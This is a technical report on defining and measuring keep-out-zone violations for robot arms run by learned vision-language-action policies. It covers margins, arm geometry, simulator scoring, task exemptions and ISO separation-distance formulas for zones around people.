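# Keep-out zones for robot arms: defining them and measuring violations under random and adversarial perturbation

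## Robot arms, policies, episodes and perturbations

A keep-out zone is a region of space around an obstacle or a person that no monitored part of a robot arm may enter. Factories have long marked out volumes that an arm and a worker must not occupy at the same time. Researchers now often train the program that drives the arm on recorded demonstrations instead of writing it line by line. Because nobody can tell from reading a trained program where the arm will go, they run the arm many times, usually in a simulator, and count how often it enters the zone. The count depends on how the tester draws the zone, defines an entry, and disturbs the scene.

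### The arm

The technical manual of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) calls a robot's jointed structure the manipulator and the tool at its wrist, such as a gripper or a welding torch, the end-effector. For keep-out zones, the manipulator has to include the gripper and whatever it holds, because a cup in the gripper can knock over a vase as easily as the forearm can.

Much current research uses arms with seven joints. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 97 simulated safety tasks, uses one of the most common, a Franka Panda with a two-finger gripper. Specifying a gripper's position takes three numbers and its orientation takes three more, so an arm needs at least six joints to control both. With a seventh, the arm can usually hold its gripper still while its elbow swings to one side.

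Engineers describe the gripper's position by a single point, the tool center point, which on a two-finger gripper usually sits between the fingertips. A computer can calculate the position of that point and of every other part of the arm from the seven joint angles and the shape of the links. It needs to do both because the elbow might not be clear of a vase even when the tool center point is.

### The policy, the control step and the episode

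A policy is the program that turns observations into the arm's next action. It runs as a loop: cameras and joint sensors deliver readings, the policy computes an action, the motors carry it out, and fresh readings come in. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, write a learned policy as a conditional probability,

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)$$

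where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the sensors have delivered up to then, $l$ is a written instruction such as "put the cup on the tray", and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network. A policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm actions is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The formula describes a distribution over actions, so a policy that samples from it can move the arm differently in two runs from the same start.

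An action is a short list of numbers. *robosuite* (2020), which presents a simulation framework for robot learning, describes two common forms: a target position for every joint, or a target position for the gripper, with or without an orientation. Luo and colleagues use the joint form. Each of their actions has seven joint positions and one command to open or close the gripper, and they send these eight numbers to the simulated arm 15 times a second.

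A control step is one cycle of observing and acting. Many policies predict a batch of future actions from a single observation, so the robot can be acting on an outdated observation. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute ran its policy at 10 steps per second and let the robot carry out eight predicted actions before planning again, so the arm moved for 0.8 seconds based on a single observation.

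An episode is one attempt at a task, from reset to success, failure or time-out. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in simulation: a random seed fixes the scene, and the evaluation program runs the policy's actions until a scripted check finds the task complete or the policy reaches its action limit. This limit affects the measured success rate. On a task of turning a mug upright, the TRI LBM Team's policies succeeded more often on the real robot than in simulation. Human operators decided when to end the real runs, and when the team cut those runs off at the simulator's time limit, the success rate fell to a level similar to that in simulation. Longer episodes can also raise the number of safety violations, because the arm has more steps in which to enter a keep-out zone.

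The running example in this report is an arm that carries a cup across a table, past a vase and a person's hand. The policy acts 20 times a second, the default in robosuite's *Robot* class, and each episode lasts 20 seconds, or 400 control steps of 50 milliseconds. If the cup travels at 250 millimeters a second, the maximum OSHA gives for robots under manual programming, it moves 12.5 millimeters per step. At that speed, a policy that commits to eight steps at a time moves the cup 10 centimeters between observations of the hand.

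### Why learned policies raise the question

Traditional industrial arms follow a stored path. OSHA's manual describes how a worker "teaches" the robot by moving the arm through the intended motion with a hand-held control while the controller stores a series of positions. Someone can then watch the program run at full programmed speed before production begins. The movement stays predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same, although OSHA warns that complex programs contain rare movements that surprise workers. Because the path exists before the arm does any work, an inspector can compare it with the position of every post and bench.

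A learned policy contains no such path. Li and colleagues explain that most VLAs learn by imitation. People demonstrate tasks, often by steering a robot remotely, and training adjusts $\theta$ until the demonstrated actions become probable given the images that came with them. One widely used collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. The training objective doesn't measure the distance to a vase. If the demonstrators kept away from vases, the policy will tend to do the same in similar scenes, but it produces its route past a particular vase only as the images arrive.

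Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, argue that more data will not close this gap. Imitation makes the policy behave more like the demonstrators but doesn't formally guarantee that it avoids dangerous motions, and some of the most relevant demonstrations, with people or animals within reach of a heavy arm, are too dangerous to record. They collected 300 demonstrations of picking up objects and putting them in a box, and used them to adapt $\pi_0$, a general-purpose VLA, to a real Franka arm. The arm frequently hit the table in the easiest task and often knocked over obstacles while completing two harder ones. According to *VLPSA* (2026), a paper on protective layers for learned policies, even policies trained on obstacle-rich data become less safe when someone rearranges the scene or adds an obstacle with an unfamiliar shape.

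Because there is no path to inspect, testers judge the motion itself. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, uses only recorded runs and needs no access to the policy's internals. Every conclusion reached this way depends on which runs the testers chose to carry out.

### From fences to shared workspaces

The first industrial robot in the United States started work in 1961, and for a long time factories protected workers by keeping them away from robots. On July 21, 1984, a hydraulic robot that unloaded a die-casting machine fatally pinned a 34-year-old operator against a steel safety pole. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research, reports that he had entered the robot's working range, presumably to clear scrap metal from the floor. CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985) lists this as the first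 documented robot-related death in the country. The back end of the robot crushed him in a spot outside the arm's working zone, where he apparently believed he was safe. NIOSH recommended physical barriers with electrically interlocked gates. Factories also came to use light curtains, pressure-sensitive mats and laser scanners, which bring the robot to a safe state when a worker enters its space. The boundary has to allow for braking, so OSHA's definition of a robot's restricted space includes the distance the arm can still travel after a limiting device has acted.

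When a robot arm and a person work at the same bench, the forbidden region has to surround the person and move with them, rather than surround the robot as a fence does. Arms built for such work reached the market in the late 2000s. OSHA's manual describes several ways of running them. With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the worker, and the robot slows down and then stops before contact. The stopping distance depends on how fast both are moving and how quickly the arm can brake. Power and force limiting permits contact but caps how hard the arm can press or strike. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, already covered such robots and, as OSHA notes, required a risk assessment to set their power and force limits. A separate technical specification supplemented it in 2016 with permissible contact forces and pressures for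 different parts of the body. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 included requirements from that specification for robots meant for shared workspaces, according to The Robot Report. The standard's second part, on complete robot installations, does not cover places the public can access, according to ISO (2025). An arm clearing plates in a family kitchen is therefore outside its scope, although many VLA researchers test kitchen tasks.

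### Envelopes, violations and perturbations

Suppose a tester forbids the arm from coming within 5 centimeters of the vase or entering a larger region around the hand, and also limits the arm's speed near the hand. The two forbidden regions are the keep-out zones. The safety envelope is the set of all arm states that violate no keep-out zone or attached speed limit. Clearance is the signed distance from the monitored part of the arm to the edge of a zone, positive outside and negative inside.

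A violation is a state outside the safety envelope. For a plain keep-out zone, that means negative clearance. A cup passing 3 centimeters from the vase has a clearance of minus 2 centimeters, so it is in violation even though it hasn't touched the vase. Near the hand, an arm can also be in violation with positive clearance if it moves too fast.

An episode can complete its task and still break a safety condition on the way, which Luo and colleagues call unsafe success. In one of their scenes, the robot must move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle stands on top of the can. The bottle falls, but the can reaches the plate, so the run passes an ordinary success check.

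A perturbation is a change to the scene, the sensors or the dynamics of the arm. For example, the vase is 4 centimeters further left, a lamp is off, or the cup is heavier than any in the training data. A tester can sample perturbations at random or search for the one that does the most harm.

### Why testers use simulators

Most benchmarks for robot arms are simulated, and the plainest reason is that real arms can break things. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, point out that physical damage is costly and hard to undo, and that an arm could do harm in a vast range of situations. Simulated collisions damage nothing real, so Peng and colleagues could run more than 23,000 evaluation episodes. The TRI LBM Team put unusual effort into real-world testing, but managed only 50 runs per task, policy and condition on real hardware, against 200 in simulation. The team cites the lack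 of standard hardware as another reason most benchmarks are simulated, since two laboratories with different arms, tables and cameras cannot easily compare results, whereas a simulated scene with a fixed seed is the same for everyone.

Perhaps the most important advantage of simulation for keep-out zones is that a scoring program can compute clearance at every step from the exact positions of every object and every link of the arm, without giving those positions to the policy. In SafeStage the scorer reads object positions, contacts and velocities directly from the simulator, while the policies work from their usual camera views and joint readings. If a policy misjudges the position of the vase, the scorer still records the mistake. The monitor in ManiGuard also checks the simulator's state at every step. It never intervenes, so the episode continues after a violation and the tester learns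 both whether the task succeeded and whether the arm stayed safe.

Measuring the same thing on a real table is difficult because objects block each other from view and three-dimensional positions have to be worked out from flat images. Tölle and colleagues considered motion-capture equipment but judged it too confined to the laboratory, and for their real-robot evaluation they drew the boxes around the obstacles themselves. The TRI LBM Team had people watch each real run and answer yes-or-no questions about it. When other staff checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs, they disagreed with 6.25% of the answers. Those questions were about visible events, such as dropping an apple. It is much harder to judge by eye whether a moving elbow came within 5 centimeters of a vase.

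The simulated physics can be wrong even when positions are known exactly. The physics engine computes which objects are touching at every physics step, which is far shorter than a control step. Several common benchmarks use physics steps of 2 milliseconds, which makes 25 per control step in the cup example and 10,000 per episode. Zhou and colleagues found that PhysX, a widely used engine, sometimes gets these contacts wrong. In a task of placing a can in a basket, it calculated that the can and basket overlapped by about 21 millimeters (the median of 99 cases), but in the episodes they traced, the two surfaces were typically 15 millimeters apart. The engine then pushed the objects apart so violently that in one episode the can went from 0.2 to 22 meters a second within a single physics step. They traced the fault to a numerical threshold in version 5.3.1, and the smaller threshold in the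 next version removed nearly all of these events. With the older threshold, a scorer that relies on the engine's contact reports can record a collision between objects more than a centimeter apart, which is a significant error when the zone around the vase is only 5 centimeters deep.

Transfer from simulation to real arms is a separate difficulty. Peng and colleagues scored policies on a physical Franka arm using the same safety rules as in simulation. The physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and the results partly agreed with those from simulation.

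## Drawing a keep-out zone around an obstacle

### Signed distance and margins

A keep-out zone is a set $K$ of points in space. Write $\phi_K(x)$ for the signed distance from a point $x$ to the zone's surface, negative inside. An arm consists of many points, so let $B(q)$ be all the monitored ones when the joints are at angles $q$. The clearance is the smallest signed distance among them:

$$c(q) = \min_{x \in B(q)} \phi_K(x)$$

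A single monitored point inside the zone makes the clearance negative, however far away the rest of the arm is.

Testers usually build $K$ by taking the obstacle $O$ and adding a margin $m$:

$$K = \{\, x : \mathrm{dist}(x, O) < m \,\}$$

A margin of $m$ enlarges the obstacle by $m$ in every direction. With a 5-centimeter margin, a cylindrical vase 6 centimeters in radius and 30 tall becomes a cylinder with rounded edges, 11 centimeters in radius and 35 tall. For a convex shape like this one, the clearance is the distance to the vase minus 5 centimeters. Thickening the arm by 5 centimeters instead gives the same clearance, because only the gap between the arm and the vase matters. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a safety system for VLAs, adds 1 centimeter to each obstacle and nothing to the arm.

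Programs that run alongside a policy need shapes they can compute with quickly, so they use simplified shapes that can differ a lot from the object. Zhen and colleagues wrap the points their cameras record in a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The hull of an open bowl includes the hollow, so a spoon hovering inside the bowl counts as a violation. Other systems use the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the object. For a 10-centimeter cube, that ellipsoid is a sphere that extends 3.7 centimeters beyond the middle of each face, even without an added margin.

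### What the margin has to cover

A scorer in a simulator has exact positions, so the margin only has to reflect how close the tester will allow the arm to come to the obstacle. On a real table, the program that keeps the arm out of the zone works from estimated positions, so it needs a larger margin to allow for errors in those estimates.

One source of error is the measurement of positions. The perception system in *VLPSA* has to ignore sensor readings of the arm itself, and it widens the ignored band around the arm by 2 centimeters to allow for depth noise, calibration drift and arm movement during a laser sweep. An obstacle that starts inside that band can disappear from the map.

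The arm also doesn't go exactly where the policy sends it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, a system that supervises a VLA while it works, model the gripper's position $p$ as critically damped, meaning that from rest it approaches its target quickly but doesn't overshoot:

$$\ddot{p} = \omega_n^2\,(p^{\text{goal}} - p) - 2\omega_n \dot{p}$$

Under this equation, the gripper trails a target moving at a steady speed $v$ by $2v/\omega_n$. For the cup moving at 250 millimeters a second, with a response rate $\omega_n$ of 50 per second, the lag is 10 millimeters. When the policy steers away from the vase, the cup keeps moving toward it for a moment.

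Finally, the cup keeps moving between checks. Suppose the camera locates the vase to within 10 millimeters, the arm lags by another 10, and the program checks only the current position, once per control step, so the cup moves 12.5 millimeters between checks. If all three errors are toward the vase, they add up to 32.5 millimeters, so a program that must keep a true distance of 5 centimeters needs a margin of 8.25 centimeters. A simulator's scorer needs a much smaller extra margin. If the cup enters and leaves the zone between two readings, it can travel at most half of the 12.5 millimeters inward, so the deepest intrusion the scorer can miss is 6.25 millimeters.

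An obstacle's movement between position updates also reduces the margin around it. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) updates the hazard's position every five control steps, or every quarter of a second. The simulated hazards move at 50 millimeters a second, so they can travel 12.5 millimeters between updates. Agarwal acknowledges that the method's constraints do not represent this movement.

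Large margins can make a task impossible. If a lamp stands 20 centimeters from the vase, a cup 9 centimeters wide passing midway between them has 5.5 centimeters to spare on each side. The cup can just get through with a 5-centimeter margin around both objects, but not with an 8.25-centimeter margin.

### Which parts of the arm count

The simplest option is to monitor only the tool center point. Suppose that point is 12 centimeters from the vase, so its clearance is plus 7. The gripper holds a 9-centimeter-wide cup by the wall facing away from the vase, so the cup's near side is only 3 centimeters from the vase, a clearance of minus 2. The elbow has also swung toward the vase. The center line of the forearm comes within 10 centimeters of the vase, and the forearm extends 6 centimeters to each side of that line, which leaves a gap of 4 centimeters and a clearance of minus 1. For the same posture,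 a scorer records plus 7 if it monitors only the tool point, minus 1 if it monitors the whole arm, and minus 2 if it also includes the cup.

Padding the zone to make up for the cup works badly because the extra distance also rules out postures in which the cup hangs on the side of the gripper away from the vase. It also does little to prevent a collision with the elbow, which may be half a meter from the tool point. AEGIS, an earlier system that Zhen and colleagues use as a baseline, attaches a manually defined ellipsoid to the gripper to represent the gripper and load together. The ellipsoid is lengthened along one axis from 11 to 20 centimeters for orange juice, milk or alphabet soup, so someone has to know in advance what the robot will carry.

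To monitor the whole arm, programmers cover each link with simple shapes. A capsule, which contains every point within a radius $r$ of a line segment, fits a forearm well. Its distance to an obstacle is the distance from the segment minus $r$. Spheres are simpler still, and *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses them for both the arm and its surroundings. With arm spheres of radius $r_i$ centered at $p_i(q)$ and obstacle spheres of radius $R_j$ centered at $o_j$, the clearance is

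$$c(q) = \min_{i,j}\big(\lVert p_i(q) - o_j \rVert - r_i - R_j\big) - m$$

The controller in that paper enforces 168 constraints of various kinds more than 1,000 times a second, so computing time is a weak reason for checking only a single point. More exact shapes do take longer to compute. Zhen and colleagues' system takes about 27 milliseconds per step, over half of a 50-millisecond control step, and spends most of that time searching for the closest points.

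Systems that cover more than the gripper may still leave parts of the arm uncovered. Agarwal puts five ellipsoids on the gripper, wrist and forearm, but none on the elbow or upper arm. VLPSA checks sample points all over the arm's surface and enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between points, so that no obstacle can fit between them undetected.

Zhen and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. Their safety filter checks each action before the arm executes it and alters any that would break the safety envelope. They ran the same policy on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with added obstacles, and varied which parts the filter protected. They ran each version for 1,600 episodes and counted an episode as safe if no object moved more than 1 centimeter, other than those the task required moving.

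| Parts the filter protects | Safe episodes | Task completed safely | Task completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 21.3% | 19.0% | 39.6% |
| Gripper and held object | 68.4% | 47.0% | 17.6% |
| Whole arm without held object | 77.5% | 46.3% | 14.7% |
| Whole arm and held object | 97.4% | 59.4% | 0.7% |

Leaving out either the upper links or the held object raised the share of unsafe episodes from under 3% to between 22% and 32%. In the VLPSA experiments on the same tasks, adding held objects to the protected geometry also helped, raising collision avoidance from 76.7% to 91.2%. Both results measure collisions and displaced objects, so they don't count an arm that passed a millimeter from an obstacle without touching it. They therefore give little indication of how often the arm would have entered a 5-centimeter zone.

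Counting a held object as part of the arm can create a violation at the moment of the grasp. Suppose the cup stands on the table 3 centimeters from the vase. The arm's clearance is positive until the gripper closes. The cup then counts as part of the arm, and the clearance drops to minus 2 centimeters, although neither the cup nor the vase has moved. Zhen and colleagues note that their mathematical guarantee does not hold across this transition. A scorer also needs a rule for it, because otherwise it will penalize the policy for where somebody put the cup. One reasonable rule would excuse the initial overlap as long as the arm doesn't make it deeper.

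### Zones in factory controllers and benchmarks

Brooks Automation, which makes the PreciseFlex robots, lets users define up to ten zones per robot. A zone is a box, a cylinder or a sphere, and the user enters it as ten numbers, one for its type, six for position and orientation, and three for size. The vase would need a cylinder 11 centimeters in radius and 35 tall. If the tool center point enters a keep-out zone, the controller cuts motor power and the robot halts. An operator can then steer the arm out by hand control, but the controller blocks any movement that takes the tool center point deeper into the zone.

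A Brooks robot checks only its tool center point against the zone, and Brooks tells users to set that point's position relative to the wrist correctly. With the cup 2 centimeters inside the zone and the tool center point 7 centimeters outside, the robot would keep moving. Changes to a zone take effect only after a reboot, so if somebody moves the vase, the cylinder stays at the old position until someone updates the zone and reboots the robot.

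Brooks says its keep-out zones, and the "stay within" zones that confine the tool point to a volume, are uncertified and do not meet Category 3, a safety standard that requires redundant, fail-safe logic. The zones with this redundancy limit speed instead of position, and Brooks says their certification is still in progress. They must be boxes aligned with the robot's axes, and they work only while a program is moving the arm. One kind limits downward speed, to 200 millimeters a second by default, because a fast descent could trap a hand between the tool and a table. A user can therefore draw a Brooks keep-out zone to protect a vase, but shouldn't rely on it alone to protect a person.

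Universal Robots' manual page *Safety Planes* describes flat boundaries instead of closed volumes. A plane limits user-defined spheres around the tool and, unless the user disables this, the elbow. The company warns that other parts of the arm may cross the boundary. A plane is also poorly suited to protecting a vase in the middle of a table, since the arm can't use any of the space on the far side of the plane.

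Researchers' definitions tend to cover more of the arm. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, generate collision-free demonstrations under the rule

$$\mathcal{A}(\mathbf{x}(t)) \cap \mathcal{O} = \emptyset \quad \text{for all } t \in [0, T]$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the volume that the robot and anything it holds occupy at time $t$, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of obstacles. This covers the elbow and the cup but has no margin, so a near miss is allowed. For some tasks in SafeStage, Luo and colleagues use a volume "around and above" the protected object. Carrying a dumbbell 20 centimeters over a pair of glasses is fine under the non-intersection rule, and can be a violation when the zone extends upward. The Brooks controller would object only if the user had drawn a tall enough box and the tool point, rather than just the dumbbell, entered it.

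### Zones that depend on what the arm carries

A robot arm can safely carry a dry sponge over a laptop, but not a full cup of water. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a large language model to identify which spatial relations to avoid, such as "above" or "under", for each pairing of the carried object with an object in the scene. To build the zone above a laptop, they copy the laptop's measured points, lift the copy to a height the arm cannot reach, and fit a smooth shape around both sets, forming a column of forbidden space. Their filter checks the end-effector position against this zone, so it has the same weakness as tool-point monitoring. A wide tray could stick out over the laptop while the gripper stays outside the column.

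The fitted shape is a superquadric, a family that ranges from ellipsoids to rounded boxes. In the simplest case, with half-widths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the zone contains the points where

$$g(x) = \left(\frac{x_1}{a_1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{x_2}{a_2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{x_3}{a_3}\right)^2 < 1$$

The quantity $g - 1$ has the same sign as the clearance, which is enough for a filter to distinguish inside from outside, but its size isn't a distance. If the column is 20 centimeters from center to side and 100 from center to top, $g$ equals 1.21 both 2 centimeters out from the side and 10 centimeters above the top. To report how deep a violation went, a tester has to compute the actual distance.

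In 40 remote-controlled runs per method on a real Franka arm, Brunke and colleagues compared their filter with one that only prevented collisions. With a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm broke at least one constraint in 59% of time steps without a filter, 42% with the collision filter and none with theirs. With a lit candle near balloons, it did so in about 50% of steps with or without the collision filter. Ordinary obstacle avoidance doesn't handle these hazards. The results for their own filter should be interpreted more cautiously, because violations were scored using the zones that the language model had proposed. If the model had overlooked a hazard, the filter would not have guarded against it and the score would not have included it.

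Brunke and colleagues tested the model's proposals separately, against more than 50 constraints they had written. When asked about one pair at a time, the model found 99% of the constraints, but only 60% of its proposals were correct. When asked for everything at once, it found 78%, and 29% of its proposals were correct. They had adjusted the wording of the final prompt until it performed well enough on their validation data, so results in unfamiliar kitchens could be worse. The errors tend toward caution, which keeps the arm out of space it could have used safely.

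In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) first have a vision-language model judge whether the task could end in an irreversible hazard, in which case the robot should refuse. Otherwise the model names the hazardous pairs of objects and the relations to avoid, and the system turns these into risk fields that vary continuously through space. To count violations with such a field, a tester would still have to choose the risk level at which the zone begins.

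Some dangers of carried objects don't depend on location. A tilted cup spills even when it is entirely outside every zone, so Brunke and colleagues add a separate penalty for rotating the gripper.

### Contact, crowded goals and soft objects

If the instruction is to pick up the vase, every success violates a strict zone around the vase. Agarwal restricts the method to objects that are irrelevant to the task, and says that tasks involving contact with the hazard need other kinds of constraint. Wang and colleagues permit some contact by keeping separate obstacle lists for the gripper and the carried object, and removing from each list the surfaces that the task allows that body to touch. Once contact is allowed, distance cannot distinguish a careful grasp from a blow, so the tester has to limit something else, such as speed or force.

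If the cup belongs on a tray that lies entirely within 5 centimeters of the vase, the policy can't finish the task without violating the zone. A high violation rate then shows only that the tester set up the scene badly. Luo and colleagues avoid this by keeping a task only if there is at least one safe way to complete it. If there is none, the tester can move the tray, shrink the margin on that side, or replace the zone with a speed limit for the last few centimeters.

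Curtains and house plants pose a different problem. They have no fixed surface, and an arm can often brush against them without harm. If the zone is drawn around a plant's resting shape, bending a leaf counts as a collision. Testers can instead judge the consequences of contact. Luo and colleagues ignore contacts that are weaker than 0.1 newtons or shorter than several frames, and the 1-centimeter displacement rule in SafeLIBERO would allow a brushed leaf if the pot did not move. But a displacement rule can miss damage to soft objects, because an arm can crush a cake without moving the plate.

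An arm can also harm the protected object without going near it, for instance by pushing a book into the vase. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the instructions for labeling failures cover the gripper, any held object and any other object that the robot moves. A clearance rule can also cover the book if it is added to the monitored set when the arm starts pushing it.

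### Switching zones on and off

Nearly every task needs some exemptions. Wang and colleagues point out that a robot that treats every point in the scene as an obstacle can't grasp or place anything. Their system uses a vision-language model to work out the target and destination from the instruction, find both in the camera image, and identify the surface under the target. Everything else remains an obstacle. If the system fails to recognize the tray, the arm stops short of it, which is annoying but safe. Mistaking the vase for the target is much worse, because the arm then moves toward an object that is no longer protected.

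Roles also change during an episode. The cup is the target at first and later part of the arm, and the tray matters only at the end. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that identifies the current target at every step and treats everything else as an obstacle. It reads the target from a few of the VLA's attention heads, internal components that reliably indicate which object the policy is about to approach. In scenes with moving obstacles, the filter outperformed a reference method that assigned the target at the start of the episode by 43% on average. The danger is that if the policy goes for the wrong object, the attention heads will point to that object and the filter will exempt it.

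Published safety scores can leave out identification errors. Zhen and colleagues gave their filters the correct identities of the target, goal and support from the simulator, so their 97.4% doesn't reflect any such errors. Their scorer also excludes those objects, since the task may require touching them. A run could therefore count as a safe success even if the arm slammed the cup into the tray and sent it sliding across the table.

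An object with no zone around it is unprotected. The AEGIS baseline protects only the obstacle that SafeLIBERO designates in each scene, and in one of Zhen and colleagues' examples the arm picked up a different object by mistake. When they kept the same gripper ellipsoid but fitted ellipsoids to all the eligible objects they could detect, the share of safe episodes rose from 72.9% to 82.8%. But safe completions fell from 55.6% to 46.3%, because the extra zones interfered with the task.

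An exemption can also last too long or cover too much of the arm. If the cup touches the tray only during the last two seconds, the exemption needs to cover only the cup, and perhaps the fingertips, for the last 40 of the episode's 400 control steps. A tester who switches off the tray's zone for the whole arm and the whole episode will also excuse a forearm that sweeps across the tray ten seconds earlier. To make overly broad exemptions visible, the tester can publish which part of the arm was allowed to touch which object and when, and count contacts with exempted objects separately.

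## Sizing a keep-out zone around a person

A vase stays still, so a margin of a few centimeters can cover the errors in locating it and steering past it. A person walking at 1.6 meters a second covers 8 centimeters in one 50-millisecond control step, which is more than the 5-centimeter margin around the vase. The person also keeps walking while a sensor detects them, a controller orders the stop, and the brakes bring the arm to rest. The zone has to be large enough that the arm stops before it and the person can meet, so the zone's size should depend on how fast each is moving.

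### The protective separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring, which slows an arm and then stops it as a worker approaches, uses a formula based on this reasoning. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification on robots that share a workspace with people. Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped prepare that part of the specification. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016), by two NIST researchers, gives guidance on applying the formula.

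Suppose a sensor measures the gap between person and arm at time $t_0$. The arm carries on for a reaction time $T_r$ while the sensor and controller process the reading, and then brakes for a stopping time $T_s$. Let $v_h$ be the person's speed toward the arm and $v_r$ the arm's speed toward the person. Three movements use up the gap:

$$S_h = \int_{t_0}^{t_0+T_r+T_s} v_h\,dt, \qquad S_r = \int_{t_0}^{t_0+T_r} v_r\,dt, \qquad S_s = \int_{t_0+T_r}^{t_0+T_r+T_s} v_r\,dt$$

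The person walks through both phases, so $S_h$ covers the full time until the arm is still. $S_r$ is the arm's travel before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is its stopping distance. The protective separation distance adds three allowances to these, as *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* sets out:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$C$ is the intrusion distance, which is how far part of a person can reach past the point where the sensor detects them. A scanner at shin height detects a leg, but the person may be leaning over the table with a hand much closer to the robot arm. $Z_d$ is the uncertainty in the person's measured position, and $Z_r$ is the uncertainty in the robot arm's position. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* puts $Z_r$ at about 0.1 millimeters, small enough to ignore. $Z_d$ is larger because it includes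 errors from the scanner's coarse resolution and from combining its readings.

If the person walks at a constant speed and the arm brakes evenly, the arm's average speed while braking is half its initial speed, and the integrals reduce to

$$S_p = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\left(T_r + \tfrac{1}{2}T_s\right) + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The usual value for $v_h$ is 1.6 meters per second, which doesn't cover someone who is running. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) takes this value from ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, as the worst-case walking speed.

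### The formula with numbers

In this example, the arm moves at 0.5 meters a second, twice the speed of the cup in the earlier example. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and the three allowances total 0.16 meters. The second column of figures is for a reaction time 0.2 seconds longer.

| Term | Reaction 0.1 s | Reaction 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.640 m | 0.960 m |
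| Arm's travel before braking | 0.050 m | 0.150 m |
| Arm's stopping distance | 0.075 m | 0.075 m |
| Intrusion and uncertainties | 0.160 m | 0.160 m |
| Protective separation distance | 0.925 m | 1.345 m |

The zone is about 0.93 meters deep with the fast reaction and about 1.35 meters with the slow one. The person's movement accounts for more than two thirds of each depth. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, assume a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 meters per second squared and a minimum distance of 0.25 meters in place of the allowances. At 0.5 meters a second, their values give a similar depth of about 0.94 meters.

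If nothing can stop the arm until the policy issues its next action, 0.2 seconds is a realistic extra delay. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023), in *Human-Robot Gym*, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot works with a moving person, give 200 milliseconds as a typical length for one action of a learned policy. They argue that a safety check made only once per action would have to be very restrictive, so their software checks repeatedly during each action. Each additional tenth of a second adds 21 centimeters to the zone, so policies that move the arm for longer between observations need much larger zones. The TRI LBM Team's policy moved the arm for 0.8 seconds on one observation, and a stop that had to wait that long would need a zone of 2.6 meters, more than most kitchens have room for. Marvel and Norcross assign the monitoring to an external observer system built into the robot's work area,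 and a stop signal from such a system doesn't have to wait for the policy.

Slowing the arm shrinks the zone by more than the reduction in the arm's own travel, because a slower arm also stops sooner, which leaves the person less time to approach. Suppose the brakes always slow the arm at 1.67 meters per second squared. At 0.25 meters per second the zone shrinks from 0.93 to 0.60 meters, and at 1 meter per second it grows to 1.68 meters. As the speed approaches zero, the formula still gives a zone of 0.32 meters, which is the distance the person covers during the reaction time plus the allowances. With the slow reaction this minimum is 0.64 meters, so the arm could not move at all while a person stood at arm's length.

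### What the distance costs

With a small protective field, a robot arm has to move slowly or brake hard. A larger field lets it move faster, but people passing by enter the field more often, and each entry stops the arm. Bajrami and colleagues at the Fraunhofer research institute for manufacturing in Stuttgart studied this trade-off in two working factory cells. They recorded where people walked over several shifts, replayed those paths against each candidate field, and chose the field that would lose the least working time. In one cell, they recommended cutting the protective distance from 1.744 to 1.435 meters. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells.

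That method still applies the formula in full. For each candidate radius, the team solved the formula for the fastest speed it allows, then used evidence about where workers usually stand only to choose among the permitted pairs of radius and speed. Treating a rarely visited spot as empty would be much riskier.

A standard monitor can slow work severely when people are often nearby. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm repeating a pick-and-place circuit near a moving person for 15,000 seconds. Under the standard rule, which assumes that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed, the arm averaged 15% of its planned pace and finished 41 laps. It finished 994 laps with a controller that used the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap between them and the arm, and could also steer the arm around them. Part of the difference comes from steering, because the standard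 rule kept the arm on its path. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes, and Parma and colleagues rely on the 0.25-meter minimum distance to absorb the error if it doesn't.

Some systems compute every position that the arm and the person could reach before the arm stops, and halt it only if the two sets overlap. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), these systems can keep an arm working with a person about 0.2 meters away, as long as they measure the person's pose continuously. Someone walking at 1.6 meters a second covers that distance in an eighth of a second, so the arm must be able to stop very quickly.

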